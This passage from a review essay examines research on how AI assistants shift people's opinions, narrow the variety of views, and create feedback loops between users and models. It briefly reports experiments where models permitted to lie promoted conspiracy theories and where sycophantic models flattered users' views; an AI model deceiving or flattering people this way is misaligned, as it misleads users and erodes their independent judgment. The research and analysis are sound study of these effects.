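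The average for the neutral chats can't show this, because high ratings that drift down cancel out low ones that drift up. Teng and colleagues therefore split those ratings into high and low in their supplement. Neither group changed significantly within the session, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did, which is decent evidence of an immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral chats also fell, although nobody had argued against them. The targeted ratings didn't change, so the gap between the two sets shrank. Teng and colleagues take the stable targeted ratings as a sign that the persuasion lasted. To test that, an assessor needs to compare the full change from first rating to last for the targeted acts with the same change for neutral-chat acts that started equally high or low. The paper doesn't report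 that comparison.

Its effect sizes are also inconsistent. For the rise in strictness at follow-up, the abstract gives a d of 2.069 and the main text gives 2.269. For the overall comparison straight after the chats, the text gives a d of 0.181. A standard way to calculate d for paired measurements is to divide the t statistic by the square root of the number of people, and the reported values (3.514 and 51) give 0.49. The abstract also describes the effect as growing over two weeks, but the ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those straight after the chats.

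A better version would randomize the direction of argument, regardless of the first rating. It would also collect two ratings on different days before the chat. The neutral chatbot would discuss the same act without taking a side, because thinking about an act for five minutes may itself change a rating.

Participants rated particular acts, so even a clean result would not by itself show that their values had changed. If a chatbot had changed someone's general view of favouritism, her judgments of acts she never discussed with it should change too. In this study, the effect did not reliably extend even to how much punishment participants thought the same wrongdoers deserved.

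### One session or a month

People use AI assistants every day, so an effect from one session may be a poor guide to a year of use. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, a press release about the history summaries, quotes the view that the effects are modest but could compound with frequent use. They could also level off once a reader has absorbed the slant, or fade between sessions. Shu and colleagues measured opinions right after reading and reported no follow-up, so their data fit all three possibilities.

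In a longer study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human. Across all 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

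| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The trial compared conversation topics. Talking about personal matters with ChatGPT made people more willing to discuss them with an AI again, and talking about other things did not have this effect. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show how a month with an AI compares with a month without one.

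There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The analysis left out 61% of the 2,539 people enrolled, mostly because they missed daily tasks or surveys, and people who disliked the conversations were probably more likely to drop out. The groups' initial preferences also differed more than random assignment would usually produce at this size, at 31.6% for personal topics and 20.2% for non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference, but the gap may mean that different kinds of people stayed in each group.

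They also found that people were more likely to choose an AI afterwards if the chatbot had often validated their feelings. But they did not randomly assign how often the chatbot did this, and people who already like confiding in a chatbot may prompt more validation. A trial could settle whether validation causes the preference by randomly assigning half the users a more validating assistant and the other half a less validating one.

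Another way to test for a lasting change is to take the AI system away and see whether its effect remains. Bowles used the same test to tell a changed preference from a response to an incentive. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified tissue images in a made-up medical task, with recommendations from a fictitious AI system that made systematic errors. When they later did the task without help, they kept making the same kind of error. Repetition also matters in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgment. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their judgments became more biased. Both tasks have a correct answer, and participants had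 no stake in it. A person's view of the death penalty may be harder to shift, and a shift may also matter more to that person.

### What people notice, and whether warnings help

Most people in the writing experiments did not notice the slant. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only 10% of participants said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when they matched the participant's opinion, and 30% said so when they contradicted it. Writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the tool suggested.

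To find out whether people noticed an AI system's influence, it is better to ask them directly which side it favoured and whether it changed their minds. Teng and colleagues instead inferred that their participants were unaware of any persuasion because they found the persuading chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. But people can know that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it. Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it unlikely that participants were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

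Warnings may not protect people from an influence they don't notice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people, before or after the task, that the AI was biased. Co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for policy messages, which carried an AI label, a human label or none.

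*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings can reduce how much people adopt an AI system's bias. One group in that research learned what percentage of the system's answers were wrong. When a task has right answers, knowing the error rate gives people a reason to check each answer the system gives. A general warning about bias is less useful to someone writing an essay, because a selection of points can be slanted even if every point is true.

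These results bear on Colburn's idea of covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. If people shift just as much after a warning, the shift doesn't seem to depend on concealment. But someone can be told that a tool is biased without recognising that it has just supplied their main argument. A more precise test would show people their own session afterwards, as Bhat and colleagues did, and then ask for their opinion again.

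### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of these results are answers to survey questions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people who said they would choose an AI later confided in one. In Ruth's trial, we would learn more from the number of evenings she spends with friends than from her stated preference.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) observed choices with real money, using a puzzle from decision theory called Newcomb's paradox. A participant may take both of two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A holds $1. She learns that an AI system has already predicted her choice, and that box B holds $3 if the system predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only box B. But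 if she trusts the prediction, she may expect to get $3 by taking only box B and $1 by taking both.

In the larger of two experiments with these boxes, 15.3% of people took only box B when a random process had filled it. The share was 42 to 45% when people believed that an AI had predicted their choice, although the system had made no real prediction. People who gave up the dollar and people who kept it thought the AI was about equally accurate, so a survey of beliefs would not have shown the difference between them.

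Naito and Shirado also compared the AI with a human expert, in imagined situations such as a job interview. People gave up the sure gain in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with an expert's prediction, and 10.6% with no prediction. So the AI influenced people, but less than the human expert they might otherwise have listened to. In another experiment, people played five rounds against a system that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 30.6% still took only box B, which paid them nothing. That is about twice the share who did so under the random process, but the figure for the random process comes from a separate experiment, so the comparison is not randomised.

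A change in belief may also affect how someone treats other people, which Guingrich and colleagues call a second-order effect. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking with a chatbot that opposed them, agreed with them or stayed balanced. People who talked with the opposing chatbot trusted it less but were more likely to change their minds in the later discussion. Those who talked with the agreeing chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner. These results are tentative because each group had fewer than 30 people, but the study did record how people behaved in a real conversation after they had finished talking with the chatbot.

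### When the change is an improvement

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied conversations similar to Martin's three evenings with an assistant. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 argue against those reasons. Belief fell sharply (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments), and the reduction was still present two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence would hardly change such beliefs because they serve needs other than accuracy.

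The ratings could have fallen for other reasons. The analysis included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more out of 100, and the ratings of such a group tend to fall anyway. The statement they rated often contained the evidence they had cited, so a lower rating could mean they had given up one argument but kept the theory. Participants might also have deferred to a machine they took to be neutral.

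Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations with 2,193 people by changing one feature at a time. Belief still fell when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the AI's answers were half as long. It also fell when the rated statement left out the person's own evidence. A single message written for the person also worked in place of a dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. To check for regression to the mean, the researchers had 203 people chat about something unrelated, such as firefighters, and then rate their theory again.

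Costello and colleagues conclude that relevant evidence accounts for most of the effect, and they suggest that people could persuade as well as the AI if they had the same facts to hand. This supports the favourable verdict on Martin under Colburn's and Ammann's tests. The finding applies to people willing to describe a conspiracy theory they believe and then discuss it. In the first of the two experiments, almost half of those who entered the survey described no such belief and were left out of the analysis.

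The same models can also mislead. In the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), models permitted to lie substantially raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when told to promote them, and lowered it when told to debunk them. People found the misleading version more informative and more collaborative, and they trusted AI more after talking with it. A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would therefore have chosen the misleading one. However, very large changes in belief were more common after debunking, and later corrections undid the harm from the misleading conversations. Telling the misleading version to give only accurate information made it much less effective, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts that people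 wrote, while the misleading conversations had little effect on them.

### From one person to a society

Multiplying a small individual effect by the number of people who use AI is not a reliable way to estimate AI's effect on an election. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people in Pennsylvania is enough to flip an election. That may be right, but a half-point shift on a survey minutes after writing an essay is not the same as a changed vote. The calculation also assumes that most voters use tools that lean the same way and that no other source counters them. In an experiment, the AI is often the only source on the subject that participants see that day. During a campaign, they also hear from newspapers, candidates and family, and perhaps from a second assistant with a different slant.

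A study can also underestimate the effect if people in the treated group talk to people in the comparison group, because both groups may then change and the measured difference will be smaller. An average can hide changes in the range of opinion. The same small average shift could come from everyone moving slightly or from a minority moving a long way, and it could leave people's views more alike or more divided.

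A trial of individuals also leaves everyone else's habits unchanged. If Ruth is one of a few nurses with an assistant and she tires of it, her friends will probably still answer when she calls. But if her friends have all come to prefer their own assistants, there may be nobody free to see her. A trial that gives the product to only a few people would not detect this effect.

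## Measuring whether a population's views are becoming more alike

Suppose 1,000 people in Joan's town will vote on the parking charge, and at first 490 favour it and 510 oppose it. Over the spring, conversations with AI assistants change 60 people's minds. If residents use many assistants that lean in different directions, about 30 people will move each way and the charge will still fail. If nearly everyone uses the same assistant and it leans towards the charge, perhaps 45 will move in favour and 15 against, and the charge will pass by 520 votes to 480. Either way, 94% of voters keep their original view, so a study of individuals would find only a small effect.

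Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Its drawback, as *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) explains, is that people's errors and decisions become correlated, so they no longer cancel out.

Views become more alike when people move towards the same position. If every resident moves a tenth of the way from their own view to the assistant's, the distance between any two residents' views shrinks by a tenth. A push in one direction doesn't by itself have this effect, because if every resident becomes half a point more favourable to the charge, they disagree with each other as much as before.

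### Better stories that resemble each other

A tool can help each person who uses it and still make the group's work less varied. The study usually cited for this is a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), evaluators judged individual stories more creative when the writers had received story ideas from an AI system, but the ideas also made different writers' stories more similar. A writer compares a suggestion with what she would have written alone, and she can't see that hundreds of other writers have received similar ones.

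*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that help from a shared AI system improves each piece and reduces effort, but the collection as a whole becomes less varied as more people adopt the system. The paper also cites a study in which the similarity persisted after people lost access to the AI. Some early experiments may overstate this loss of variety because they gave people little chance to go back and forth with the system. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people moved further from the first suggestions as the interaction went on and recovered much, but not all, of the lost variety.

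The amount people produce also matters. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes research on an art platform where the average piece by AI-assisted artists was less novel, but the artists made so many more pieces that they added more novel work in total. Whether AI narrowed art on that platform therefore depends on whether one measures the average piece or all the work on offer.

These experiments concern stories, images and ideas. A novelist can take a plot from an assistant without changing her beliefs, so research on beliefs needs a way to count views.

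### Counting effective claims

Suppose an assistant answers many questions about parking charges, and its answers contain ten different claims. Counting the claims gives 10 whether they are equally common or one of them appears in nearly every answer. A better measure takes their frequency into account. If pᵢ is the share of claim i, the effective number of claims is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is larger when the next claim is harder to guess. When ten claims each have a 10% share, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, and D is 10. When one claim has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the entropy is 0.55 × 0.598 + 9 × 0.05 × 2.996, or about 1.68, and D is about 5.3. The second set of answers is as varied as one with about 5.3 equally common claims.

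Ecologists use the same formula, which they call Hill-Shannon diversity, to measure the variety of species in a habitat. The effective number is easier to interpret than entropy, because a source with twice the effective number of claims is twice as varied. In the example, entropy falls by only 27%, while the effective number falls by nearly half.

The measure does not account for the content of the claims, so ten arguments for the charge score the same as five for and five against, and ten false claims score the same as ten true ones.

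### The Copenhagen study

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this measure to language models because they were concerned about knowledge collapse, in which the range of ideas people can find shrinks as models become their main source. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways. The models answered each request twice, once from memory and once with search results, which makes about 1.7 million answers. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that implied each other. For comparison, the researchers used up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic.

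Every model was less varied than the web pages. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the pages, so it was about 16% less varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives this shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more varied the pages were than GPT-5.

The true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Rare claims take a long time to turn up, so a small sample makes a varied source look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each source they had seen from the number of claims that occurred only once. If 200 claims out of 1,000 occur once, for example, roughly a fifth of any further claims would be new, and the sample covers about 80% of the source. They then trimmed the samples to equal coverage. The web pages were often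 already below that level, so their score understates their variety.

Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the common view that the variety of models' answers is staying low or falling. Search results also raised the average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. When the topic was about a particular country, the models' English answers reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language version for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none.

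The study measures what is available from chatbots and from search, which gives little evidence of how much of it people take in. Few people read 40 pages about K-pop, and if most open only the first search result, they read the same page. Slightly different answers from a chatbot could then give a population more variety than search does in practice.

### From varied answers to varied beliefs

An assessor has to measure people's views as well as the answers they hear. People can hear the same answer and still disagree, because they weigh its points differently or don't believe it. They can also all remember the same conclusion after hearing varied answers.

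The effective number also works for this. Suppose a researcher asks Joan's neighbours in spring for the main reason behind their view of the charge, and they give ten reasons equally often. By autumn, 55% name congestion and the rest divide evenly among the other nine reasons. The effective number of reasons has fallen from 10 to 5.3, which could happen even if the number who support the charge stayed the same.

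Little research has followed people in this way. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, gather evidence that models narrow language, perspectives and reasoning. Their case is strongest for language. When models polish Reddit posts, news articles and essays, the texts become more alike and reveal less about their writers' politics, personality or age. That protects privacy, but it can also hide signs a doctor would want to see, such as the tendency of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease to drop small words and repeat themselves.

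Much of the evidence on perspectives concerns the models themselves. For instance, GPT-3.5's answers to questions about values and morals varied much less over 1,000 runs than answers from people of different cultures do. An experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha studied people writing with AI help. According to Sourati and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Indian participants who had this help when writing about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to rituals and other regional details. The essays don't show whether the writers came to think about their food differently. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how people's reasoning changes.

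### Words that spread through speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into it. The Max Planck researchers who found more AI-favoured words in recorded talk have since extended their work. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had marked as spontaneous, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, updated in 2026). For each word ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have used it without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release.

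In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below, after people had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. Use of other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained elevated. In a sample across all subjects, "delve" rose only 9%, and in sports podcasts it declined slightly.

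Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

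This is good evidence that people absorb words from chatbots without noticing. But absorbing a word from a common source can make speech more varied, at least at first. Suppose speakers say "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5%, and the shares then change to 90% and 10%. The effective number of words rises from 1.22 to 1.38. Variety falls only if "delve" later replaces "explore", or if people drop several other words for it. Vocabulary is also a weak guide to opinion, since people can use the same word to argue for or against a parking charge.

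The influence may reach people who never use AI. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a University of Southern California news article, Sourati says he would feel "a pressure to align" if many people around him spoke and thought in a certain way. Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network with one highly connected source that never changed its word, and the word spread to members who had no contact with that source. Sourati is describing what he expects, and the simulation shows only what could happen. To measure the effect, researchers could give an AI assistant to randomly chosen school classes, then compare test results from pupils in those classes who chose not to use it with results from similar pupils in the other classes.

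### A preference for existing policies

A bias that many models share could shift a population's views even if people spread their questions across several products. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Wynes, Shah and Milardović at the University of Waterloo found such a bias in policy advice. They wrote 24 basic dilemmas and presented each as a choice about either a new policy or an existing one, with trade-offs of 1 to 100%. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in total, and recommended the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

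In one case, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against the pause. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot recommends keeping it. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so a second opinion from another chatbot would usually have the same bias toward the status quo. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear preference for existing habits.

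Some of this could come from the wording of the questions. In the turbine example, a chatbot that tended to answer "no" to any proposal would reject both the pause and its repeal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that had this tendency and also favoured doing nothing more often than people did. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on Swiss referendums. Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. Asking half the questions as "Should we keep this?" and half as "Should we repeal this?" would help separate a preference for existing policy from a preference for the word "no".

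If the bias passes to users, which these studies did not test, residents of a town with a parking charge would become more inclined to keep it, while residents of a neighbouring town without one would become more inclined to oppose introducing it. Opinion would become more alike within each town but differ more between the two towns.

### Coming together or splitting apart

Sycophancy should make views less alike, the opposite of homogenisation. If an assistant tells both supporters and opponents of the charge that they are right, the two sides should move apart even though they use the same product. An assistant that remembers each user's opinions could strengthen this effect. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *Sycophantic AI increases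 attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics and warn that people's preference for agreeable chatbots could create echo chambers.

The overall spread of opinion may not reveal a split. Suppose half the residents drive to the station, half do not, and everyone rates the charge from 0 to 10. The variance of their ratings (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between the groups' averages.

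| | Drivers' average | Non-drivers' average | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone more alike | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Groups split apart | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

After the split, the gap between drivers and non-drivers has doubled and each group has become more uniform, but the total is the same as before, so an assessor who reported only the total would miss both changes.

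Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether AI advice widens such gaps. They gave 1,510 Americans some of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money and how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chat narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

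When Conlon and Schwardmann told a chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did not clearly widen or narrow the gap. So sycophancy works against convergence, but the ordinary chatbot also raised points that people had overlooked, and these had a larger effect. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after using the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also say that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes did.

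A chat of at most four minutes can't show the effect of an assistant that has a year of someone's conversations in memory. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that their measure doesn't capture the spread of opinion in the population. The averages of two groups can move closer together while people within each group move further apart.

A population can also split into groups that talk mostly among themselves. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 people discuss political topics in chat rooms and let them switch rooms. When an AI suggested messages based on the user's own position, people sorted themselves by opinion about as much as before. When the suggestions also took account of the other members' views, sorting decreased. Telling people to take account of those views themselves, without AI help, had no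 detectable effect. Whether AI suggestions reduce sorting can therefore depend on how they are designed.

Ordinary conversation also makes people's views more alike. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion brought the most extreme members of a group 0.37 points closer together when no AI had helped them prepare, and 0.56 points closer when an AI had.

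Researchers could distinguish homogenisation from fragmentation by randomly assigning whole towns to an assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, or no assistant. They would put the same questions to the same residents several times over a year, including residents who never used AI, and ask for reasons as well as ratings. If views are homogenising, variance should fall both within and between groups, whereas if they are fragmenting, the gap between groups should grow, especially in towns where the assistant has memory. Repeating the questions would also let researchers check whether the assistant had merely helped people answer more consistently, which reduces variance without changing what they think.

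Both predictions could also come true. Residents might divide more sharply over the charge while nearly all of them argued about congestion. The variance of their ratings would then rise, and their effective number of reasons would fall.

### When less variety is an improvement

If ten explanations for the moon photographs are in circulation and nine are false, the effective number falls from 10 to 1 when everyone accepts the true one. Martin's change of mind was part of such a fall. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people agreed with an AI more often when checking facts than when evaluating opinions, which is roughly what one would want if the AI is right. But people also became more certain after the fact-checks, so an AI that made errors could spread them and make people unduly confident in them.

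Shared habits have other benefits. Sourati and colleagues note that too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect.

Having similar views is a disadvantage when people rely on one another to catch mistakes. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a difficult disease correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three is then right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all adopt the diagnosis of a model that is right 85% of the time, each doctor improves, but the majority is right only 85% of the time because all three make the same mistakes. If the model were right 95% of the time, the patients would be better off despite the loss of independent opinions.

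Before collecting data, an assessor can therefore separate the survey questions that have an established answer from those that don't. For questions with an established answer, the report should give accuracy next to variety, so that a shared correction doesn't look like a loss. For the others, the assessor should look at which reasons have disappeared. Joan's neighbours might learn that the charge wouldn't kill off the railway, and so stop saying that it would. But if they stop mentioning the hospital staff who drive in before the first train, the town has lost a relevant fact, even if its residents now agree more.

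## Testing for feedback loops between people and models

The studies described so far examine only how an AI system influences its users. But developers also train AI systems on what users write and how they rate answers. If Joan's neighbours come to discuss every transport question as a matter of congestion, the next version of their assistant may learn the habit from them. This is a feedback loop, in which models influence people and then learn from the people they influenced.

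Suppose Joan counts cars at the station one morning and concludes that a parking charge would cut traffic by 10%. She tells an AI assistant this and gives a high rating to an answer that agrees with her. The developer trains the next version on many such chats and ratings. When Joan asks the new version about the charge, it predicts a cut of about 10%, and she takes this as confirmation. She has counted one morning's evidence twice, because she doesn't know that the answer came partly from her. Now more confident, she gives an even higher rating to the next answer that agrees with her. The developer then makes the same mistake by treating her new rating as fresh evidence, although the model's answer helped produce it.

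*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls Joan's half of the mistake "correlation neglect". A person treats her own information and the AI system's as independent when they overlap, so she mistakes agreement for corroboration. One person's chats hardly affect a model with millions of users, but when many users share a belief, the model can repeat it to all of them, and they can make the same mistake.

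### Why filtering out AI text is not enough

Model collapse, a better-known problem, is a feedback loop in training data. Shumailov and colleagues described it in Nature in 2024. When developers train models on text that earlier models produced, the later models lose information about the original human text. Researchers can study this without involving any readers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) trains a model on 50,000 passages of ordinary text, trains the next on that model's output, and continues for ten generations. Each generation starts from the same base model, so changes can pass from one to the next only through the text.

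The loop between Joan and her assistant runs through people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that the usual remedies for model collapse don't address it. A developer can keep text from before the AI era, filter out machine-written text or pay people for new writing. But if Joan writes to her council herself, using reasons she absorbed from the assistant months earlier, even a perfect filter will classify her letter as human-written.

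The two loops can meet in the work of the people developers pay to rate answers. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that these annotators may pass their work to another AI model, or that their own use of AI may influence their judgments. A developer could catch the first group by checking how they work, but the same check may miss the second group because they are doing what the developer asked.

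### A threshold for false belief

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that evidence can hardly change. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chats.

In the mathematical model, an AI model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage by which a charge would cut traffic. In each round, every user makes a private observation that is correct on average but contains random error. A user's private estimate is the average of her observations so far. She then combines it with the AI model's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

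Certainty here means precision, which is one divided by the variance. Two equally good independent observations have twice the precision of one. If pᵢ is the precision of member i's private estimate and qᵢ the precision of the combined belief, then

qᵢ(next round) = pᵢ(next round) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(this round)

The weights wᵢⱼ make up the trust matrix, a table of how much each member trusts each other member. At a weight of 1, a member counts the other's stated certainty in full, at 0.1 they count a tenth of it, and at 0 they ignore it. The AI model gives every user a weight of λ₁, every user gives the AI model a weight of λ₂, and users don't talk to one another.

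To find the threshold, we can follow some certainty around the loop. A user passes it to the AI model, which counts a fraction λ₁ of it. The AI model does the same for all N − 1 users, adds up the results and announces its belief, and each user counts a fraction λ₂ of that. One lap therefore multiplies the group's certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, before anyone has observed anything new. For 100 users and one AI model:

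| Trust on both sides | Multiplication per lap | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | Beliefs converge on the truth |
| 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | Beliefs converge on a false value |

Qiu and colleagues prove that the combined beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 when the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is greater. (The printed theorem refers to the private estimates, which always converge on the truth, but the proof is about the combined beliefs.) Below the threshold, each echo is weaker than the one before, and new observations eventually outweigh it. Above the threshold, the echoes grow by 21% per lap in this example, while new observations add only a fixed amount per round. The earliest observations dominate because they have echoed for longest.

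The equations also give the size of the error. With trust of 0.11, observations from the first ten rounds permanently keep about 61% of the weight. If a misleading news report made everyone's observations 10 points too high in those rounds, the town's beliefs would stay about 6 points too high, however much accurate evidence came later. If trust were 0.09 instead, the error would fade.

If the early observations contain only random error, the result is much milder. The 100 users' mistakes largely cancel out, and the belief they settle on typically misses the truth by about 2% of the typical error in a single observation. "False" in the theorem means "not exactly true". The danger comes from an early error that many people share and from growing certainty.

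### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that nobody corrects for the echo. The loop would stop if Joan could report only what she had seen for herself, but few people could separate that from what they had picked up in a year of conversations. Warnings help to some extent, but in the last experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people warned about AI errors still made more mistakes with a biased system than people who worked alone.

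General distrust could also help. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that when an AI system is weak and mostly repeats what a person already knows, she can do better by trusting it less than its accuracy deserves. Her double counting then does less harm, though she still does it. In Qiu and colleagues' model, lower trust can bring the product below 1.

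The threshold depends heavily on trust staying the same as the group grows. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 on both sides would be enough to cross it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI model averages its 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01. The product is then 100 × 0.01 × λ₂ = λ₂, so beliefs go wrong only if λ₂ exceeds 1, meaning that users credit the model with more certainty than it states. The same is true with a million users if the model averages them all.

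Much therefore depends on whether real training is closer to adding or averaging. More ratings give a developer a more precise estimate of what users like, which resembles adding. But users respond to the confidence an assistant expresses, and that doesn't become a million times greater because a million people use it.

The model also leaves out most of the evidence that AI systems get from elsewhere, such as measurements, experiments and computer-checked proofs. In the model, such evidence would reduce the lasting error without moving the threshold, which depends only on trust, though in practice evidence can change trust too. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that varies slowly, but a public scandal could halve users' trust in a week. In the example with trust of 0.11, that would cut the product from 1.21 to about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues leave open how fact-checking and independent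 evidence interact with the loop.

Finally, the unknown number must have a true value, as the effect of a charge on traffic does. There may be no true answer to whether the charge is fair to the hospital staff, and on such questions the mathematics can describe growing certainty but not growing error.

### Faster updates and personal assistants

Other models of the loop, all from 2026, suggest which design choices matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each person receives one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages the views of the people she listens to with the output of an AI system that learns from the same population. The best possible result is the plain average of everyone's original evidence. Even without AI, a population with a large and a small group misses this average, because members of the large group mostly hear one another.

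An AI system that updates quickly reproduces this distortion and feeds it back to people. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain speed, essentially no weighting of the two groups in the training data improves learning in every society they consider, though some weightings do at lower speeds. Improving learning in every society is a demanding test, because the societies cover every combination of AI use in the two groups. If one group is twice as large as the other, they also include societies where contacts within a group are more than 40 times as likely as contacts across groups. A fast-updating assistant could fail this test and still help Joan's town.

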